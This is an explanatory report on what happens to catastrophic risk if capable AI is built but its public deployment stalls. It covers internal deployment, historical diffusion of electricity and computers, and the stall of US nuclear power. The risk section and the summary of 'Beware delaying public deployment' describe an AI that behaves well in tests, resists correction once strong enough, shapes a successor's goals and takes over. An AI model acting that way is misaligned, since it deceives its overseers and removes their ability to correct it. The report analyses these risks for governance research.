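# If transformative AI arrives but its deployment stalls: what happens to catastrophic risk

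## What does it mean for AI capability to arrive while its deployment stalls?

A deployment stall is a long delay or halt after a company has trained a capable AI model but before the model is widely used. Other technologies, including civil nuclear power, have stalled after they were shown to work. A stall in AI deployment might reduce the risk of catastrophe because hardly anyone would be using a dangerous system, but the system would still exist, and the few people with access to it would have exclusive use of it.

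Part of this scenario has already happened. In 2026, Anthropic kept one of its most capable models, Claude Mythos, from the public for months while its own staff worked with it. AI as a whole has not stalled, though. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the number of people using general-purpose AI at almost a billion.

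### Transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which applied it to AI that "precipitates a transition" at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Taken literally, this definition rules out transformative AI whose deployment stalls, because a system that is never deployed causes no such transition, however capable it is.

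The research group Epoch, quoted in *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk*, defines transformative AI as AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did "if deployed widely". Under this definition, AI can be transformative even if no one deploys it. Forecasters often quantify the change, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

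A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models that exist at a given time. Some models always fit that description, so a frontier model need not be transformative.

### From the training run to the wider economy

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three moments: when a capability first exists, when it enters widely used products or workflows, and when it begins to affect things like productivity and national security on a large scale. They point out that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Dividing the path into six stages makes it easier to see where a stall might occur.

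To train a model, a company runs a very large computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Older models already help with this. OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding system, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of later Codex releases.

**Internal deployment** is a company's use of a model it built, before or without any release. Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, and later reported that the model had made its staff about four times as productive on average. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) stresses that a model at this stage is already doing real work, often with fewer safeguards than a customer's version would have. Employees may use a version that complies with any request, and the company may let it edit code or start training runs. Some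 models are later released to the public, while others, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes, are only ever used inside the company.

**Limited release.** A chosen set of outside organisations gets access. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for a limited number of external partners, is an example.

**Public release.** Anyone who signs up or pays can use the model, subject to the developer's safeguards. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. A developer can also publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Bengio and colleagues warn that nobody can recall such a model and that its safeguards are easier to remove.

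**Adoption** happens when a person or organisation decides to use the technology. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors in 2024 reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023.

**Diffusion** is the spread of the technology through an economy, measured by how intensively people use it as well as how many have tried it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reports that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which work through intermediate steps before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Use rose sharply only when GPT-5 began switching to them automatically.

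The boundaries are not perfectly clean. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* puts a separate step between a capability, such as a language model, and a product built on it, such as an AI code editor. Internal deployment also continues after public release, so *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines internally deployed models by the sensitive work they do, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same models. The narrower definition, which covers only the period when the developer alone has the model, is more useful for studying a stall.

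During that period, a gap opens between the capability of the models a company uses itself and that of the models the public can use. This is called the internal-public gap. Some gap is normal because a company has to test a model before selling it, but a stall at the point of release can make the gap much wider.

### What a stall is not

In a deployment stall, an AI model exists but its use is held back, and its makers can carry on building the successor. A pause in development is easy to confuse with a stall but is close to the reverse, because it holds back the next model. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios about advanced AI, proposes such a pause. Semafor reported that it calls for the United States and China to cooperate on temporarily pausing frontier AI research. The aim, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), is to put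 off superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040, while spreading power across more companies and countries.

Slow technical progress also differs from stalled deployment, because there may be no transformative capability to hold back. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow or level off before 2030, for instance because developers run short of data or energy. Narayanan and Kapoor also make this distinction. Their view that AI will change society slowly won new supporters after GPT-5 disappointed some users. They found this strange, because they argue that the effects will come gradually *even if* capabilities keep advancing rapidly.

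From outside, stalled deployment can look like stalled capability. If a company's public products stop improving, it may have reached a technical limit or it may be keeping its best systems for internal use. Kwon and Casper note that regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist or what those systems can do.

The difference between a deployment stall and technical stagnation matters most when the stall ends. A stall can produce an overhang, in which unused capability builds up and can then come into use all at once, whereas stagnation leaves little unused capability.

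### Four versions of a stall

In the simplest case, the developer withholds the model. It may do so out of caution, or to gain a competitive advantage by using the model to speed up its own research. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear answer on what AI companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected the companies to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment. The group is small, but its members know the field firsthand.

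Law or liability can also block release. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay on the AI Futures Project's notes blog, cites two cases from that year: US export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable and government restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Liability could hold back release without an explicit ban. If a company has to pay for substantial harm that its model causes, selling the model to millions of people exposes the company to claims, while using it in-house mostly does not. The essay raises the concern that liability rules would therefore delay public release and leave internal use untouched.

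Deployment can also stall because a model costs more to run than ordinary customers would pay. One researcher in the interviews predicted that companies would hold back their largest models "not only because it's not economical but also because it risks distillation". Distillation means training one model to imitate the outputs of another, which competitors could do with a released model. The researcher expected companies to distill their own models and sell the cheaper copies. Customers would then see a steady flow of new products while the strongest model remained unreleased.

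Finally, users and the public may refuse a model that is on sale, either out of habit, as with the "thinking" models that hardly anyone selected, or in a public backlash. Institutions can be slow to change even when they would gain from it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology. Unlike in the other versions, anyone can sign up for the model, including criminals, even if hospitals and banks stay away.

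### Three catastrophic risks

**Loss of control** means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people can no longer correct. It could happen if a company let an AI with unintended goals do most of its research, and that AI built a more capable successor with the same goals. The successor might behave well in tests and resist correction only once it was strong enough to succeed.

**Misuse** means people deliberately using AI to cause serious harm. A group without expert training might use a model to help make a biological weapon, or a hostile state might use one to find and exploit weaknesses in a power grid. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

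**Extreme power concentration** means that a few people gain power that no institution can check. The leaders of a company or government might control an AI that can do the work of thousands of loyal experts, and use it to outmanoeuvre courts, rivals and voters. The AI may do exactly what those leaders want.

How bad any of these would be depends partly on resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the risk from the same model can be acceptable in one society and unacceptable in another, depending on how resilient each is when the model is released. A delay might therefore help if people use the time to patch software or prepare for outbreaks, but it might achieve little if they can't access the models they need to prepare for.

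### Two rival theses

One view holds that a stall makes AI safer. It rests on a premise from Narayanan and Kapoor: "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." They see many steps between a gain in capability and any effect on society, and people can intervene at many of them. A hospital can decline to let a model make diagnoses, and a regulator can require a human signature. Many of these limits lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They conclude that society should worry less about how fast capabilities grow and focus on the deployment stage, with resilience as the main defence against catastrophe.

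Narayanan and Kapoor start from the premise that AI must be deployed to cause harm. If that is true, delaying deployment delays the harm and gives institutions time to prepare. They do not recommend a stall themselves, however, and they want AI's benefits to reach people.

The opposing thesis is that the danger lies with those who already use the system internally, so that a stall hides the danger or makes it worse. *Beware delaying public deployment* sets out the reasoning as a loop:

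1. A company deploys an AI internally, and the AI helps to build a more capable one.
2. The company releases the more capable AI to the public. If that AI has both the desire and the ability to take over, it does so.
3. If it does not, the company puts it to work internally, and the loop starts again.

In this scenario, the catastrophe happens after a public release, but the essay argues that intervening at release would be too late. By then, the AI that did the earlier research inside the company has already shaped the goals of the AI that takes over. The same process can concentrate power if those goals belong to a handful of people rather than to no human at all. On this view, delaying release also leaves outsiders less able to react, because a wide gap between internal and public AI gives them little idea of what AI can do.

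The author advises against delaying public release unless development and internal deployment slow down too. They call this advice tentative and accept that delay is probably good for preventing misuse in the near term.

Much of the disagreement is about who counts as a user. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly have in mind doctors, farmers and firms, whose habits and rules change slowly. In *Beware delaying public deployment*, the most important user is the AI company, which can use a new model the day it is ready. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, likewise starts from the premise that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them.

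How much this early use matters depends on how far AI can speed up its own improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove the outside bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems. But they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

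## How fast do powerful technologies spread, and is AI spreading differently?

New technologies have usually taken decades to change an economy, even when nobody tried to slow them. This makes a deployment stall hard to recognise, because a technology that eventually succeeds can show little economic effect for twenty years. AI has reached people far more quickly than electricity or the telephone did, but most of its users still depend on it much less than a 1929 factory depended on its electric motors.

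### Electricity in American factories

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, made factory electrification the standard example of slow diffusion. At the time, American companies had bought huge numbers of computers, but productivity had hardly grown, and economists could not agree why. David pointed out that the same thing had happened with electricity.

Thomas Edison introduced central power stations for electric lighting in 1881, but electric motors took almost forty years to make up over half of the mechanical power capacity of US manufacturing. At the end of the 1880s, their share was still well under 0.5% (David 2000, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*). It was about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright 2003) puts it at just over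 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

Price explains part of the delay. Electricity became much cheaper for factories only after about 1914, as large regional utilities took over from generators on factory sites. But David and Wright attribute most of the delay to the old factories. Plants designed for steam or water power still worked, and replacing them was not profitable.

In an old plant, a central engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Many owners who bought electric motors kept the shafts and used each motor to turn one section of them, an arrangement called group drive. The machines still had to stand where a shaft could reach them. The bigger gains came with unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. Owners could then put all the machines on one floor, in the order materials moved through the plant. The building could be lighter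 because its walls no longer had to support the shafts, and owners could rearrange one department without shutting down the rest.

Productivity grew much faster once factories had made these changes. For about three decades, US manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups. Electricity was only part of the cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages, after inflation, were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to use labour efficiently. David and Wright think that electrification and this change in the labour market reinforced each other.

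There is also a mathematical reason to expect the largest gains late. Suppose a new method halves the cost of making something, and let *s* be the share of output made with it. Average cost falls to 1 − *s*/2 times its old level, so the growth rate of productivity equals the rate at which *s* rises divided by 2 − *s*. If adoption follows the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, *s* rises fastest at 50%. Because 2 − *s* keeps shrinking after that, productivity growth peaks later, when *s* is about 59% in this example.

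David used this history to argue only that 1990 was too early to write off the computer. It did not show that a boom had to follow, or when, and he noted that companies can also invest heavily in unproductive technologies that they later abandon.

### Arrival and intensity of use

Electricity did not spread unusually slowly. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies, ranging from transport and steelmaking to computing and health care, in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies spread faster than older ones, and Comin and Hobijn observed in a 2008 draft of the paper that this acceleration began long before digital technology.

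The average lag is a poor forecast for any single technology. In the draft, the average was 47 years and the standard deviation was 39 years. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation in lags, three times as much as differences between countries did.

An adoption lag measures only how long a technology takes to arrive. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) separately measured how intensively countries use a technology once they have it. Their method relies on the growth of a technology, such as telephone lines, following a similarly shaped curve in different countries. A curve further to the right means that telephones arrived later, and a lower curve means that the country uses them less, even after allowing for its income.

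Comin and Mestieri applied this method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found that poor countries have been catching up in how soon they get new technologies, but falling further behind in how much they use them. Intensity of use outside the West averaged 47% of the Western level. Average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000, and in their model the patterns of diffusion account for about three quarters of the increase. Late arrival accounts for much of the widening in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use for much of it in the twentieth.

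If AI follows this pattern, most of the gains from a chatbot available in every country could still go to the countries and companies that use it most. Deployment can therefore stall after everyone has access, and counting users would not reveal it.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended this research to 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*. The average lag was 51 years for the telephone, 14 for the personal computer, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. Their fitted trend, extended to 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, implies a lag of about eight years. So even taken at face value, the historical record does not suggest that AI will need 45 years to arrive. The lag depends heavily on when one starts counting, though. Electric cars have a lag of 37 years in the same data because the count begins with a 1973 General Motors prototype.

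Fink and colleagues also report that the gap in intensity is closing for technologies invented after 1990, which would be good news for AI, but the evidence is weak. The only such technologies in the data are three generations of mobile network, measured by how many people live within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. For the internet, developing economies were at only about 44% of the intensity of advanced ones.

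### Why measured productivity can fall first

A company that adopts a major new technology has to train its staff, redesign their work and learn from mistakes. Accountants do not usually record these efforts as investment. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) showed that measured productivity can therefore dip and later surge, in the shape of a J.

A hypothetical company has 100 workers who produce goods worth $10 million a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and work out how to reorganise the business around AI. In the third year they return to production, and the new methods raise output a little above its old level.

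| Year | Goods produced | Unrecorded know-how created | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10.0 million | none | $100,000 |
| 1 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $90,000 |
| 2 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $90,000 |
| 3 | $10.5 million | none | $105,000 |

The official figures show productivity falling 10% and then rising almost 17% in a single year, but both changes are misleading. In each of the first two years, the company still produced $10 million of value, but a tenth of it was know-how that the figures left out. In the third year, most of the rise comes from ten people returning to their old jobs, and the remaining $500,000 is a return on the $2 million of know-how.

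For a whole economy, the error in measured productivity growth depends on how fast the stock of hidden know-how is growing and how fast new investment in it is growing, each weighted by its share of output.

*measured growth − true growth = (share of hidden capital × its growth) − (share of hidden investment × its growth)*

Early on, investment grows faster than the stock, so official figures understate productivity growth. Later the stock grows faster and the figures overstate it. Once the two grow at the same steady rate, the error disappears.

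This effect can be substantial. In the published version of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) adjusted US figures for hidden investment in computer hardware and software, and found that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. In the 2018 version, they calculated that hidden AI investment would have to be 2.7 to 4.1 times recorded AI investment to explain the 2017 shortfall in US output. They thought this was possible for 2017, but AI spending in earlier years had been too small to explain much of the slowdown.

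The J-curve means that a technology may still prove valuable when productivity is flat. But a dip in productivity is not a good reason to expect a boom, because a company that spends two years on a useless reorganisation goes through the same dip. The model assumes that hidden investments are worth what they cost, and economists estimate their value partly from share prices, so the estimates would be too high in a stock market bubble.

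### Speed limits, and the case against them

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan lists what slows each stage of that process. Researchers developing new methods tend to work on the same few ideas. Companies turning those methods into products find that a system can be capable without being reliable. A model can pass the bar exam, for example, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. Early adopters have to learn what the product is good for. After that, organisations have to change how they work, and sometimes a legislature has to change the law.

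These limits are tightest where mistakes can kill people. Self-driving cars took decades, partly because developers needed experience on real roads to make them safe. Doctors who want to hand decisions to a chatbot face malpractice suits, professional codes and medical device regulations. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasts instead show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan notes that this does not seem to be because radiologists are better than AI at some identifiable task.

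AI may also speed up parts of a job that weren't causing the delay. In their guide to the thesis, Narayanan and Kapoor note that earlier technologies have already made many tasks efficient, and that the remaining bottlenecks often come from regulation or other outside constraints. In a lawsuit, both sides can use AI to produce more documents without reaching a verdict any sooner.

Critics have disputed the choice of electricity as a precedent. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that social media, search engines and smartphones are better comparisons, and that these spread within years. It also argues that AI can do some of the thinking itself, whereas earlier general-purpose technologies only gave people better tools. It adds that a list of failed predictions of radical change does not show that nothing radically new will happen.

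The same reply also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's more specific claim that general AI models do not remove the need to write large amounts of product code by hand. Their example was social media recommendation systems, which can need around a million lines. Since then, AI has written about 90% of the code of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, and some companies now write very little code by hand. This is strong evidence that the work of turning a model into a product limits the speed of deployment less than it did. It is much less relevant to how quickly hospitals and courts adopt AI.

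The critic concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the job market will be unrecognisable by 2035, but objects that a slow change can still be unprecedented.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out a limitation that is more important for catastrophic risk. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they explain that slow diffusion supports their view of the labour market, but their view of misuse rests on a separate argument about resilience.

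### Trying AI and relying on it

More than a billion people now use AI. ChatGPT went from 100 million users to about 200 million in the year after its initial burst of growth, which Narayanan and Kapoor took as a sign that it had run out of curious early adopters. Growth then picked up again, and in September 2026 OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users.

Counts of weekly users include both programmers who hand whole projects to AI and people who asked for one recipe, so they don't measure how much AI is used. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Averaged over all workers, that is 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. Narayanan gives the corresponding gain in labour productivity as 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures are more than two years old and describe the beginning of adoption.

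The same survey found that generative AI reached 40% of adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached 20% after three. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a computer was expensive and a chatbot is cheap or free, and that people who owned a computer may have used it for many more hours. Measured by hours, AI might even have spread more slowly. Their critic answers that a survey of adults misses AI that companies build into their own software, and probably the heaviest individual users too. Both objections are reasonable, but the first implies that the comparison overstates how fast AI has spread, and the second that it understates it.

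Professional use has the same ambiguity. Most American doctors say they use AI, but that includes software that transcribes dictated notes. Even a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion doesn't rely on it the way a factory with no steam engine relied on electricity. AI companies have noticed that access is not enough, and OpenAI now sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on uses like personalised advice about pesticides.

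Productivity statistics are an obvious place to look for signs that AI is already changing the economy. In February, Ma (2026) described in *Fortune* how the J-curve had entered the debate about AI's effects. The Decoder reported the most optimistic reading, from Brynjolfsson, an economist who helped develop the J-curve. He estimated that US productivity grew by around 2.7% in 2025, against an average of 1.4% over the previous decade, and concluded that the country was moving from the investment phase into a "harvest phase". The Decoder also noted that he co-founded an AI consulting firm.

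One good year is weak evidence for that conclusion. Productivity growth varies from year to year for reasons unrelated to technology, and the 2.7% includes their effects. The extra growth, 1.3 percentage points, is also larger than the total gain that Narayanan's figures imply for 2024. AI could account for all of it only if people had begun to use AI much more, or much better, within about a year. If AI were replacing labour, we would expect output to rise while employment did not, but this can also happen when companies become cautious about hiring. Higher productivity also doesn't guarantee higher wages. During the British industrial revolution, wages stagnated for about half a century while industry advanced.

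### Could AI remove its own bottlenecks?

The adoption lags measured for electric motors and telephones may be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread if AI can do the work that slows its own adoption. A company in 2026 can ask an AI model to redesign its work, write the software and train the staff, whereas an electric motor could not help a factory owner in 1900 redesign the factory.

The economist Jack Triplett made a version of this argument about computers in 1998. He objected to David's analogy between computers and electricity because computing power was getting cheaper far faster than electricity ever had. David replied that the price of electricity had fallen slowly at first, by 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, and then by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. More importantly, he thought the pace of adoption depended on how hard it was to change everything around the new technology. Computers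 did spread somewhat faster. Their share of the services that businesses got from their equipment rose from roughly 0.5% to 38% in about 18 years, while electric motors took about 25 years to make the same rise in their share of factory power. David thought even this comparison overstated how much faster computers had spread, because the figures for computers account for improvements in quality and those for motors do not.

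The case for treating AI as an exception is stronger, because AI is getting cheaper and can also do some of the work needed to deploy it. How much this helps depends on what is slowing deployment.

Some obstacles to the spread of AI have mostly gone. Nobody has to buy new equipment to try a chatbot, and a company can offer a new model to its existing customers on the day of release. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is new. People who came to the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to it while prices fell, whereas AI users have to decide at once whether a new capability is worth adopting. But Narayanan and Kapoor think easier access has sped up diffusion only slightly, because people's habits change slowly and organisations change more slowly still.

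AI can also speed its own adoption by doing some of the skilled work involved. It already writes much of the software that connects models to the rest of a business, and a sufficiently capable system could take over the work that OpenAI's engineers do for John Deere. New companies may matter more here than established ones, many of which use AI the way factories first used electric motors, by attaching it to an arrangement designed for something else. A new company can organise itself around AI from the start instead of waiting until its old systems need replacing.

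Permission is harder to automate. An AI system can prepare an application to a medical regulator overnight, but it cannot grant the approval or find out in a week what happens to patients over five years. Physical work also faces delays, since a better design for a power line does not give anyone the right to build it across a farmer's land. More capable AI might help indirectly by making the problems caused by delay so obvious that voters and officials change the rules, though air traffic control shows that people can tolerate obvious problems for a very long time.

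AI researchers have expected a long gap between capability and use. Sarma and colleagues cite a large 2023 survey in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The wording of such questions can shift answers by ten to fifteen years, which is far too little to explain the 69-year difference. The respondents may have been right about how strongly institutions resist change, but they may also have failed to think through what an economy would do with machines that are better than people at everything, including persuading institutions to adopt them.

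Past lags are therefore a reasonable guide to how quickly hospitals, power grids and courts will adopt AI, but a poor one for software companies, especially AI developers, whose staff already know how to use the model.

### How far AI has stalled

As of December 2026, AI in general has not stalled. Companies keep releasing new models, and the number of users is still growing. Heavy use is concentrated in work such as programming, where people can check the results quickly and few rules restrict the use of AI. Medicine and other safety-critical fields are adopting AI slowly, but no more slowly than the history of electricity would suggest, so their slow pace is weak evidence of a stall.

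The clearer case of AI spreading differently is the delay before release, when leading companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. The usual slow pace of adoption cannot explain this delay, because customers have not had the chance to adopt or reject those models.

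## Why did civil nuclear power stall, and what did that do to risk?

Civil nuclear power spread quickly in the United States for about a decade before utilities stopped ordering new plants. The same science is also used to make weapons, so this history offers a rare look at how risk changes when ordinary customers abandon a technology but governments do not. The stall probably prevented at most about one serious reactor accident. It had no visible effect on the number of nuclear weapons, and air pollution from the coal and gas plants that ran instead of reactors killed many people.

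### From 42 orders a year to none

American utilities and government agencies ordered 7 reactors in 1965, 29 in 1967 and a record 42 in 1973, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. They ordered 4 in 1975, 2 in 1978 and none in the next 25 years. They cancelled 124 of the 259 reactors they had ordered in all.

The stall didn't show in the industry's output for decades, because reactors already under construction kept opening and operators learned to keep them running for more of the year. The number in operation rose from 42 at the end of 1973 to a peak of 112 in 1990, and nuclear power's share of US electricity rose from 4.5% to 19%. The number of reactors then fell, but in 2003, 104 reactors generated about a third more electricity than 112 had in 1990.

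The French government, by contrast, decided in 1974, just after the first oil shock, to expand nuclear power rapidly with technology from the American company Westinghouse, according to *Nuclear Power in France* by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. There was no public or parliamentary debate about the plan. A single utility, EDF, runs all 57 of the country's reactors.

Germany began with similar ambitions. According to OSW, a Polish research institute, Germans once expected reactors to supply as much as half of their electricity. West Germany built 30 and East Germany six, and in the 1990s nuclear power supplied about 30%. But no new construction started after 1982, and Chernobyl turned politicians and the public further against nuclear power. The last new plant opened in 1989, according to World Nuclear News' *A guide*. At the start of 2011, Germany still had 17 reactors,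 according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany*, and they supplied roughly a quarter of its electricity. After the Fukushima accident in Japan that March, Angela Merkel's government decided to close them all, and the last ones shut in April 2023.

China started building nuclear power late and is still building. EIA's *China’s nuclear power capacity nearly doubled since 2016* (2026) reports that Chinese companies build reactors in batches of six to ten, with standardised design and licensing. Between 2012 and 2021, they took an average of six years to finish a reactor, compared with about nine years worldwide. Even so, nuclear power supplies only about 5% of China's electricity, according to IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* (2026).

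| Country | Operating reactors | Share of electricity | New building |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 94 (March 2026) | 17% (2025) | Two reactors finished since 2020, at one site |
| France | 57 | 67% (2024) | Six planned, none under construction |
| Germany | 0 | 0%, down from about 30% in the 1990s | None |
| China | 60 (May 2026) | About 5% (2025) | 36 under construction |

France built its fleet from an American design while Americans were cancelling theirs, so the reactor technology cannot by itself explain the stall.

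### Why American reactors became so expensive

Most technologies get cheaper as producers gain experience. Economists often describe this with a power law, *C = a·x*<sup>−*b*</sup>, where *C* is the cost of one unit and *x* is the total built so far. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2<sup>−*b*</sup>. The learning rate is the proportion saved, 1 − 2<sup>−*b*</sup>, so at a learning rate of 20%, each doubling cuts the cost by a fifth.

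Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, estimated a learning rate of minus 115% for 107 American nuclear plants. This means that each time the country doubled its nuclear capacity, the cost of a new plant rose to about 2.15 times its previous level. They also examined four standard designs separately, in case combining them had obscured savings within each one. Costs rose for all four, and in three cases the first plant was the cheapest.

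*Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) found that nuclear costs in seven countries fell quickly at first, then turned sharply upwards in the late 1960s and 1970s. Researchers disagree about whether the rise was inherent in nuclear power. In a Breakthrough Institute study, which the institute summarises in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus argued that it was not. They collected costs for 349 reactors in the same seven countries and found that the American increase was unusually steep. In South Korea, where one utility designs, builds and runs every plant, costs fell continuously.

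In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected that costs rose from the 1970s onwards in almost every country in the data. The exception was South Korea, whose figures came from its own nuclear utility and were not independently audited. They also objected to the use of "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction.

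This omission matters a lot for a project that takes years. Suppose a reactor has an overnight cost of $5 billion, which the builder borrows in equal annual instalments at 10% interest. If construction takes five years, the builder owes about $6.1 billion at the end. If it takes ten years, the builder owes about $8 billion for the same steel, concrete and labour.

Koomey and colleagues are right that costs generally rose, and including interest would make the rise steeper. But the increase varied greatly between countries, which they attribute to each country's institutions, laws and social conditions. The two sides therefore disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Large plants built on site are prone to rising costs, and how much they rise depends on who builds the plants and under what rules.

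### Regulation, redesign and weak demand

Regulation is the most popular explanation for the American increase. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts, reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger mainly blames the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US safety regulator, for repeatedly tightening its rules. Rule changes were especially damaging when a plant was already half built.

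Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost of one Westinghouse design into 61 items and found that indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary site buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The reactor itself had stayed the same. A 1988 Department of Energy cost database listed some of the reasons: safety rules had multiplied, designs kept changing, crews had to redo finished work, and managers were preoccupied with inspections. Workers' morale was low as a result.

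Productivity on nuclear construction sites also fell. In 1987, crews working on the containment building, the thick steel and concrete structure around a reactor, installed 40% less steel and 50% less concrete per hour than in 1976. Productivity fell in the rest of the construction industry too, but it fell five to six times faster on nuclear sites. Interviews with skilled workers suggested that they got nothing done for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools or materials, or for another crew to get out of the way.

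The regulator's share of the blame is hard to measure. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the rise in containment costs from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff directly interfering with construction. That figure can't be applied to the whole increase, because the containment structure's direct costs were only 3–4% of the plant's total. Even for containment it is probably too low, since safety rules also influenced the redesigns and working practices that they count separately. Missing tools, on the other hand, are mostly a management problem. St. Lucie 2, a reactor in Florida, was built in only six years while other projects were in chaos.

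Utilities also needed less new capacity than they had planned for. US electricity generation grew by about 7% a year in the decade before 1973, fast enough to double in ten years. From 1973 to 1982 it grew by only about 2% a year, according to EIA figures, which would take 35 years to double it. A utility that had ordered a reactor in 1973 could easily find halfway through construction that it didn't need the electricity.

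The stall began before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted in March 1979. Orders had collapsed four years earlier. Koomey and colleagues point out that utilities had made 40% of their cancellations before the accident. Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* reports that construction costs rose by 190% across the 48 reactors that companies began from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident. The accident did add to the difficulties of plants still under construction. The regulator demanded more documentation, and productivity on nuclear sites dropped abruptly between 1979 and 1980.

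The 1986 Chernobyl accident had a more direct effect in Europe. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the following year, and by 1990 Italy had closed all four of its plants. Opponents in the United States never won a national ban, but nuclear power stalled there too because they could block individual projects and because costs rose.

### The cap on liability

Fear of lawsuits did not stop American reactors, because Congress had addressed it early. The government economists Gielecki and Hewlett recount that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the industry's liability for a catastrophic accident. Private insurers at the time would cover only $60 million per plant, and companies did not want to build something that could bankrupt them. The act required operators to buy that insurance, added $500 million of government cover, and capped total liability at $560 million.

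Congress later replaced most of the government's money with a fund that the whole industry pays into after an accident. Each operator now carries $500 million of insurance for its site. If the damage exceeds that, every operator in the country pays up to a fixed amount per reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion. In return for the cap, operators give up some legal defences, so victims of a serious accident do not have to prove negligence. In 2024, Congress extended the arrangement to 2065.

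The worst accidents would cost far more than $16 billion. In 2016, the Japanese government estimated the cost of Fukushima at 21.5 trillion yen, or about $190 billion at the time. After an American accident on that scale, the $16 billion would cover less than a tenth of the bill, and Congress would have to decide who paid the rest. The act therefore subsidises the industry by moving part of its largest risk to the public. It also weakens an operator's financial reason to prevent the worst accidents, so preventing them depends more on the regulator.

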